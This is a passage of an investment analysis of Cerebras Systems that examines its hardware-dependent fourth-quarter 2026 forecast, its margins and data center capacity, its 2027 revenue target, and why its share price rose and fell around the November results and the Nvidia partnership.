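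### The forecast depends on hardware

Bob Komin, the finance chief, said cloud revenue would be flat in the fourth quarter because Cerebras lacked data center capacity. Core cloud revenue was $145 million in the third quarter. If it stays there, hardware will have to bring in the remaining $165 million to $185 million of the forecast revenue, roughly double the third quarter's $86 million. That would be the highest quarterly hardware revenue since at least the start of 2025.

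This split is an inference, but even if cloud revenue grew by 10% instead of staying flat, hardware revenue would have to rise by at least 75%.

Feldman's comments on the earnings call support the inference. He told analysts that long waits and higher prices for GPUs had created an opportunity for Cerebras, "particularly on the hardware side", Wheatley reported. Morgan Stanley's analysts also attributed the strong fourth-quarter forecast to hardware sales, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期*, 2026).

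Comparing the new forecast with what analysts expected in June, as S&P Global reported it, shows how far the year has shifted towards hardware.

| 2026 core revenue, $ million | June consensus | Implied by November forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 290 | about 455 | +165 |
| Cloud | 542 | about 497 | −45 |
| **Total** | **832** | **about 952** | **+120** |

Hardware revenue now looks likely to rise by about 27% in 2026, whereas analysts in June expected it to fall by 19%. Cloud revenue looks likely to fall short of their forecasts. 24/7 Wall St. described the move from one-time hardware sales to recurring cloud contracts as the structural change that management had been engineering. That change will probably reverse in the fourth quarter, with cloud revenue falling from 63% of core revenue to about 45%.

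#### Can hardware explain the higher margin?

Selling more hardware would not by itself raise the gross margin to 48%. In the second quarter, hardware's core gross margin was 39%, lower than the cloud business's 42%. If the cloud margin stayed at 42%, hardware would need a margin of about 53% for the company to reach the middle of its forecast.

Both businesses were more profitable in the first quarter, when margins were 42% for hardware and 53% for cloud. At those margins, the expected mix of sales would produce an overall margin of 47%, the bottom of the forecast range. Cerebras therefore needs to return to roughly its first-quarter margins to meet the forecast.

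Cerebras could raise its gross margin in several ways. Scarce GPUs may let it charge more for its machines, as Feldman's remark suggests. The CS-4 should also be cheaper to build. It has half as many components as the CS-3 and its production is 60% more automated, according to an analyst's note carried by Webull. In the cloud business, management said in August that renting systems back was reducing the margin, according to Zhitong Finance. The margin would therefore recover as Cerebras replaced the rented systems with its own. Management's long-term target is a gross margin above 60%.

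### Who is buying the machines?

The simplest way for Cerebras to reach the forecast would be a larger order from an existing customer, the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. The university paid Cerebras about $80 million in the third quarter and could have accounted for nearly all of its hardware revenue. But a larger order would undo some of Cerebras's progress in reducing its dependence on Abu Dhabi.

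Amazon or Oracle might also buy machines before the end of December to prepare for their 2027 launches. According to 杨's account of the August earnings call, management said that the backlog contained no orders from Amazon or other hyperscalers, so a fourth-quarter sale to one of them would come from a new order.

Some machines are certainly going to customers' buildings as part of the Nvidia partnership, but NVIDIA didn't say how many or for whom.

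The jump may also have more to do with the product than with the buyer. Cerebras announced the CS-4 on 18 August and planned to ship the first systems by the end of September, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*. Customers who knew a faster system was coming had a reason to postpone their orders. If they did, some of the fourth quarter's sales are delayed from the second and third.

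#### Will the sales recur?

If hardware sales doubled in the fourth quarter and then fell back to $86 million, cloud revenue would have to rise by about $89 million, or more than 60%, to keep total revenue from falling.

Revenue is unlikely to collapse completely. Core hardware revenue was between about $70 million and $122 million in every quarter from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, so Cerebras can probably count on a similar amount. The other $50 million to $100 million is much less certain.

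Three hardware orders of just over $30 million each would supply the whole increase, and 杨 reported that Cerebras signed six deals worth more than $30 million each in the second quarter. Because so few orders can make that much difference, the business is hard to predict.

In August, management asked investors to pay more attention to total core revenue than to the split between cloud and hardware, because large cloud deployments and hardware shipments can shift the mix from quarter to quarter. That advice is sensible for judging a single quarter but less helpful for forecasting 2027, since only the cloud revenue carries over.

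### The record on quarterly forecasts

Cerebras has beaten both of the quarterly forecasts it has made as a listed company.

| Date of forecast | Days left in the quarter | Core revenue: forecast ($ million) | Core revenue: result ($ million) | Core operating margin: forecast | Core operating margin: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 7 | about 194 | 209.9 | −32% to −30% | −16% |
| 12 August | 49 | 214 to 216 | 230.9 | −25% to −23% | −14% |
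| 12 November | 49 | 310 to 330 | not yet known | close to break-even | not yet known |

Cerebras made its June forecast with only a week of the quarter left, yet underestimated revenue by 8% and the operating margin by about 15 percentage points. A company normally knows its costs much better than that so late in a quarter, so the forecast was probably very cautious. If Cerebras exceeds its fourth-quarter revenue forecast by about 8% too, revenue will be roughly $345 million.

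The November forecast may be harder to beat, though, because it depends heavily on hardware. If one large delivery slipped from late December to early January, Cerebras could miss the range even if it kept all its customers.

Cerebras has also raised its full-year forecast twice. The midpoint was $860 million in June and is now 10% higher. But all these forecasts covered periods that had already begun, so they don't show how well Cerebras can predict the following year.

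### Tripling revenue in 2027

Feldman said in November that he expected revenue to triple in 2027. Tripling the new 2026 forecast gives $2.82 billion to $2.88 billion, slightly less than the $2.92 billion analysts expected.

Cerebras had already said in its August release that it planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027". Zhitong Finance's translated account of the August call gives the figure as "more than double", but 杨's account agrees with the release, so "more than triple" is almost certainly right.

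The difference affects how much the Oracle and Microsoft deals appear to be worth. If the earlier forecast had been for a doubling, the 2027 forecast would have risen by up to $1.1 billion after Cerebras signed them. But the earlier forecast was "more than triple", so the increase was less than $0.2 billion, all of it from multiplying a higher 2026 figure by three. The new forecast is therefore not evidence that the deals are large.

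The 2027 target may be slightly lower than investors expected. The $2.92 billion consensus is 3.3 times the 2026 revenue that Cerebras forecast in August, which is a natural reading of "more than triple". Customers may have taken machines earlier than planned, which would have moved some revenue from 2027 into the fourth quarter of 2026, or Feldman may have rounded the number. The missing "more than" is weak evidence of a cut, but the 2027 target isn't a clear increase.

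#### The growth it requires

Revenue of $2.85 billion means an average of about $713 million a quarter, three times the third-quarter figure and more than twice the fourth-quarter forecast. Starting from $320 million, revenue would have to grow by about 35% every quarter:

| | Core revenue, $ million |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 320 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 431 |
| Second quarter | 581 |
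| Third quarter | 783 |
| Fourth quarter | 1,055 |

Core revenue grew by 10% in each of the last two quarters. The fourth-quarter forecast implies growth of 39%, most of it from hardware. Cerebras would need four more quarters almost as strong to meet the forecast for 2027.

The backlog gives the target some support. At the end of March, Cerebras expected to turn about $4 billion of it into revenue within two years. If revenue follows the path in the table, it would total roughly $4.6 billion to $5 billion over those two years, so existing contracts would cover most of it. But Cerebras made the $4 billion estimate before it fell behind on OpenAI's first capacity.

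#### Data centers

Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts of data center capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, 24/7 Wall St. reported, up from just over 600 in August. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how early in 2027 it arrives.

If hardware revenue stays at about $455 million in 2027, cloud revenue would have to reach about $2.4 billion, nearly five times the 2026 figure. At the prices in the OpenAI contract, which work out to $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt a year, Cerebras would need an average of 270 to 360 megawatts running in 2027. Its third-quarter cloud revenue corresponds to roughly 65 to 87 megawatts at those prices.

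If running capacity rose steadily from 75 megawatts in January to 700 in December, it would average almost 390, enough to meet the revenue target. If no new capacity opened until July and the total then rose steadily to 700, the average would be about 230, too little even at the higher price. Cerebras could meet its goal of 700 megawatts by December and still miss its revenue target by a wide margin.

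If Cerebras sold more machines, it would need less capacity of its own. Each extra $500 million of hardware sales would replace roughly 55 to 75 megawatts of that capacity, so large orders from Oracle or Microsoft would be especially useful.

#### Factories and new systems

Manufacturing looks less likely to hold the company back. Cerebras has added production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, as part of a planned tenfold increase in manufacturing capacity. It said in August that it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC.

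Growth through renting requires many more machines than growth through sales, because a rented machine brings in less revenue in its first year. This could explain a tenfold increase at a company that plans to triple its revenue.

Cerebras also has to move to new products while it grows. In November the CS-4 was close to full production, about three months after its launch. The company says setting up a CS-4 takes hours instead of days, which would help it fill a new data center quickly. The next system, the CS-5, will probably contribute little to 2027 revenue. Cerebras plans to preview it in early summer and is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens a second per user.

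The CS-4's efficiency matters most while power is scarce. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. Futurum Group reported up to ten times the token capacity but didn't say whether that was for the same power use. If that figure is for a whole system, the gain per watt would be smaller than tenfold, because a CS-4 has three wafers instead of one and uses more electricity.

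Even a tenfold gain in output per megawatt would not raise revenue tenfold. Cerebras would earn more from each megawatt that serves customers who pay by the token, but OpenAI has agreed to buy megawatts. Unless the price it pays per megawatt rises with output, OpenAI would receive most of the benefit. Cerebras would still need to open the data centers on time to be paid.

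## The 17% rise in the share price and what followed

Cerebras's shares were up 17% only briefly. On Friday 13 November, the first regular trading day after the results, they closed at $108.72, 11.2% above Thursday's close of $97.75. By 27 November they had lost the whole gain. They rose 17% on 1 December for a different reason.

### How much the shares rose

The shares rose 17% in extended trading, which takes place before and after the main US trading day of 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Far fewer investors trade during these extended hours, so a small number of orders can move the price a long way.

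每日经济新闻's *Cerebras Systems盘后上涨12%* (2026) reported that the shares were up 12% by 4:12 p.m. on Thursday, and 中国证券报's *业绩超预期，美股AI芯片龙头盘后大涨超19%* (2026) reported a gain of more than 19% by about 6:20 p.m. Wheatley, writing at about the same time, gave 17% in his headline and "almost 18%" in his text. At about 4:20 the next morning, 东方财富网's *美股AI芯片公司Cerebras盘前大涨近20%* (2026) still put the gain at nearly 20%, but its *美股盘前* (2026) reported a gain of just over 13% by 7:11 a.m.

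Reuters wrote that the shares "surged about 17% on Friday". This was probably another premarket reading rather than the full day's gain, since the photograph with the story is time-stamped 6:59 a.m. in New York. The shares were up more than 18% four minutes after trading opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras大涨超18%* (2026).

The shares climbed as high as $120.44 and then fell back. Griffin (2026), in *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Climb 11.2% on Earnings Beat*, gave $108.72 as the last price. He called it a midday price, but it was almost certainly the close. InTickers used the same figure in an analysis dated Sunday 15 November, when the latest available price was Friday's close. The "midday" price for 11 November on the website that published Griffin's article also matches that day's close.

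| | Share price | Change from $97.75 | Below the $185 offering price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close on 12 November | $97.75 | | 47% |
| 4:12 p.m. that day (calculated) | about $109.50 | +12% | 41% |
| At the 17% in the headlines (calculated) | about $114.40 | +17% | 38% |
| Highest price on 13 November | $120.44 | +23% | 35% |
| **Close on 13 November** | **$108.72** | **+11.2%** | **41%** |

After a 17% gain, anyone who bought in the share sale would still have had a loss of 38%. The shares would have had to rise 89% from $97.75 to return to the sale price of $185.

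Reuters calculated that the 17% rise would add nearly $4 billion to the company's market value if it lasted. The gain at the close was worth about $2.7 billion, assuming about 243 million shares. That share count is based on the $24.19 billion market value on 30 November given in Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). It is about 10% higher than the count just after the IPO, probably because employees and customers have since received some of the shares they were owed.

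A gain of 11% is also less unusual for Cerebras than it would be for most companies. The price rose by $10.97 on 13 November. Over the 14 trading days to 30 November, it moved by an average of about $11 a day, counting any jump from the previous close, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

Before the results, option prices implied that the shares would move 13.7% up or down, according to Basis Report's *Cerebras Systems Beats Estimates, Surges 17% on Microsoft Deal*. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and they cost more when traders expect the price to swing widely. The Basis Report article isn't very reliable, since it gives Thursday's regular closing price as an after-hours one. If its options figure is right, the 17% rise was larger than traders had expected, but the closing gain was smaller.

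The trading volume was more unusual. Griffin counted 36.2 million shares traded on Friday, more than four times the average and slightly more than Cerebras sold in its IPO.

### Why the shares rose

Cerebras published its results, forecasts and cloud deal together, so the share price that day can't show how much each of them mattered. Comparisons with other dates and other companies are more helpful.

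Friday's close was slightly below the price at 4:12 p.m., so what investors learned or thought about after the first twelve minutes had little net effect on the price that day. This favors explanations based on the written results and forecasts over those based on what Feldman said later in the evening. But the later news may have included good and bad items that cancelled out, such as the Microsoft deal and the delay in delivering OpenAI's computing.

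#### The forecasts

The higher forecasts are the best explanation for the rise, because they are the clearest difference between this report and the previous two. Revenue beat expectations by only about as much as in August, when the shares fell.

| Report | Forecast change in core revenue from the quarter just reported | Core gross margin, latest and forecast | Share price the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
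| June | +1% | 47%, falling to 36% to 38% | −19% shortly before the close |
| August | +2% | 41%, falling to 38% to 40% | about −12% late in the session |
| November | +39% | 37% to 41% (estimated), rising to 47% to 49% | +11.2% at the close |

Cerebras forecast both fast growth and higher margins only in November. 中国证券报 reported that the company's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was 18% above the analysts' average and that Feldman expected hardware margins to improve markedly over the next few quarters.

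The shares had fallen 63% since the eve of the August report and expectations had dropped, so good news was more likely to surprise investors. Three reports are too few to prove much, and they don't show how much of the November rise came from the forecasts and how much from the low starting price.

#### The surprise profit

Reuters put the "surprise profit" in its headline. Cerebras reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million, while analysts had expected an adjusted loss of $38.4 million, according to LSEG data that Reuters cited. The difference was about $68 million, or 28 cents a share.

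Without interest on its cash, Cerebras would almost certainly have made a loss, so investors had little reason to pay $11 more per share for this profit. The headline could still have affected the price in the first few minutes, when many traders and trading programs act on the main figures before anyone has read the accounts.

Wheatley gave a more convincing version of this explanation. He thought investors were impressed by the company's growth and "perhaps even more so by its progress toward profitability". He pointed to the adjusted operating margin, which excludes interest and was much better than the company had forecast.

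#### The Microsoft deal

The deal with Microsoft probably contributed to the rise, though less than the forecasts did. Cerebras did not disclose the deal's value, did not raise its 2027 revenue target and at first did not name Microsoft.

The shares' reaction to other partnerships gives conflicting evidence. The Oracle deal, also of undisclosed size, did not stop the shares from falling in the autumn. But the shares rose more after Nvidia announced a partnership on 1 December than they had after the third-quarter results, although neither company gave financial terms. Investors evidently sometimes pay more for the shares because a partner is famous, before they know what the partnership is worth.

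#### Huang's resignation and the week's trading

Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since its founding, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, a few hours before Cerebras published its results. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over while the board looked for a successor. Nvidia's shares opened 14% lower and closed down 4.34%, leaving them almost 11% lower for the week, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026).

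Commentators disagreed about what this meant for other AI companies. Reuters wrote that the resignation had made investors more anxious about AI spending, and that Cerebras's results calmed them. But 财联社 reported that Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager at Argent, called the resignation an excellent opportunity for Nvidia's competitors. Shares in two of those competitors, AMD and Broadcom, each rose by more than 5% that day.

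Neither theory fits Cerebras well. Investors already knew about the resignation during Thursday's trading, so they could have bought Cerebras shares then if they had wanted an alternative to Nvidia's. Instead, the shares fell about 3% that day from Wednesday's price of $101.08 (Ryder, 2026, *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Price Up 7.9%*). They began to rise sharply only when Cerebras published its results.

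On Thursday Cerebras's shares moved more like those of companies that rent out AI computing than like AMD's. CoreWeave fell almost 7%, and Nebius fell more than 16% after reporting its own results. This isn't surprising, because most of Cerebras's revenue now comes from renting out computing too.

Cerebras's shares were already up 9% for the week before the company reported, which also weakens the idea that they rose from relief after a bad week. They had closed at $89.68 the previous Friday, according to Byerly's *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Up 7.8%* (2026). AI shares generally had a mixed week. On Wednesday, the day before Cerebras reported, CoreWeave's shares jumped 24.7% after it reported strong sales, which revived confidence in AI spending, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026).

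Relief could still have contributed to the rise if investors were comparing the price with October's rather than the previous week's. The shares had lost more than half their value since late September, so almost any sign of strong demand might have attracted buyers.

#### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price jumps, some short sellers buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further.

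Basis Report argues that short sellers buying back shares added to the rise on 12 November. It puts short sales at 19.8% of the company's shares and estimates that the rise would otherwise have been 10% to 12%. If that percentage refers to all 243 million shares, short sellers eventually had to buy back about 48 million, as many as normally changed hands in six days. Buying on that scale could move the price.

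There is no direct evidence that short sellers bought back shares that evening or the next day. US brokers report short positions only twice a month, so even the official count can't show how many shares they bought back on a particular day. Many short sellers were also under little pressure to buy, since anyone who had sold short at $164 in early October still had a large profit at Friday's high of $120.44.

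The rapid rise and fall on Friday is consistent with short sellers rushing to buy and then stopping. It is equally consistent with ordinary investors buying at the opening and others selling to them at the best price in weeks. The closing gain of 11.2% was within the range that Basis Report expected without buying by short sellers, so by its estimate their buying had no lasting effect on the price.

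### Analysts cut their price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time. Several analysts changed their targets for Cerebras around the time of the report, and most lowered them.

| Firm | Date | Old target | New target | New target compared with $108.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | 9 November | $290 | $190 | |
| Wedbush | 13 November | $190 | $205 | 89% higher |
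| Needham | 13 November | $300 | $200 | 84% higher |
| UBS | by 13 November | $250 | $155 | 43% higher |

Griffin listed Wedbush's $205 price target but not the previous one. The new target was a small increase from $190, which Wedbush had set four days earlier when it cut its target by a third, according to 金融界's *韦德布什：将Cerebras Systems目标价下调至190美元* (2026).

Needham cut its price target by a third on the first trading day after Cerebras raised its forecasts. Needham's analysts had little reason to expect less revenue, so they probably lowered the multiple of revenue they thought investors would pay. The old target valued Cerebras at about 26 times its planned 2027 revenue, and the new one at about 17 times. At Friday's close, the shares traded at about 9 times.

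The cuts therefore had more to do with outdated targets than with the results. Analysts had set many of those targets when the shares cost more than $200. Rosenblatt's target of $300, for example, dated from 19 August.

Needham and UBS kept their "buy" ratings. Griffin counted 12 ratings of "buy" or "strong buy", one "hold" and one "sell". The "sell" probably came from Weiss Ratings, which had lowered its grade from D to D− on 4 November. InTickers also rated the shares a "sell" on 15 November. The "buy" ratings are weak evidence that the shares are worth buying, since analysts remained positive while the shares lost more than half their value.

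### The gain disappeared by the end of November

Cerebras closed at $94.24 on Friday 27 November, according to EconoTimes. The shares had fallen 13% in two weeks and were 4% below their price before the results, despite the higher forecasts and the Microsoft deal.

The reason for this decline is less clear than the reason for the rise. Investors had more time to consider the weaker parts of the report, especially the late delivery to OpenAI and the forecast of flat cloud revenue. Griffin also noted that a law firm was investigating possible claims by investors. But US law firms often announce such investigations after a share price falls, and few investors would sell because of one.

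Employees may also have been selling. The last lock-up restrictions ended on 9 November, three days before the results. Companies commonly forbid staff to trade in the weeks before results, when they may know things the public doesn't. If Cerebras did the same, many employees would have had their first chance to sell freely in the days after the report. Early investors who don't work for the company could have sold sooner.

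Interest rates, which may have caused the shares' fall on 18 August, were also high. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5% on 10 November, and traders thought the Federal Reserve was almost certain to raise rates in December, Xinhua reported. But investors already knew this when they bought the shares on 13 November, so rates alone can't explain why they changed their minds.

On Monday 30 November the shares recovered to $99.56, just above their price before the results.

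### The second 17% rise

Cerebras and Nvidia announced their partnership the next day. The shares were up more than 9% before the market opened, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Shares Climb More Than 9% in U.S. Premarket After Nvidia Collaboration* (2026), and up 26.67%, at $126.11, at 10:40 a.m. They closed 17.29% higher, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026), which works out to about $116.77.

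The November and December rises are easy to confuse because both involve a 17% figure. In November, the shares rose 17% in extended trading, but the gain had shrunk to 11% by the close, while in December they closed up 17%. As in November, news reports published during the day gave higher figures than the closing gain, including the 26% in Reuters' headline.

The partnership mattered to investors because it eased the fear that had hurt the shares around the start of October, when OpenAI ran its new Ultrafast model on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's decision to combine its systems with Cerebras's wafers suggests that it thinks the wafers are still useful. Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley wrote that the partnership helped disprove the view that Cerebras's product was "a flash in the pan" or had a technical flaw, Inquisitr reported. He also expected it to give Cerebras access to more customers.

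GuruFocus, a stock-research site, was more cautious. It agreed that the partnership supported the case for Cerebras's technology but noted that the deal had not yet produced revenue, and it called the shares expensive at about 32 times the company's forecast 2026 revenue.

The shares also look expensive compared with expected profits. Reuters put their price at 53 times the earnings analysts expected over the next 12 months, against 25 times for AMD and about 10 for Nvidia. If Reuters used the 30 November closing price, analysts expected earnings of about $1.86 a share, or roughly $450 million in total. Profits would have to grow very quickly from the third quarter's $29.8 million to justify even the price before the Nvidia announcement.

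Reuters reported that the median price target among 13 analysts was $207, still 77% above the closing price on 1 December.

The higher price would help Cerebras if it sold more shares to finance its growth. Raising $5 billion would take about 43 million new shares at the 1 December close, down from 51 million before the results.

At about $116.77, the shares were 19% above their price before the November report but 37% below the offering price. The rise after the third-quarter results had already disappeared two trading days earlier, when the shares were below their pre-report price. Almost all of the December gain came from the partnership with Nvidia.
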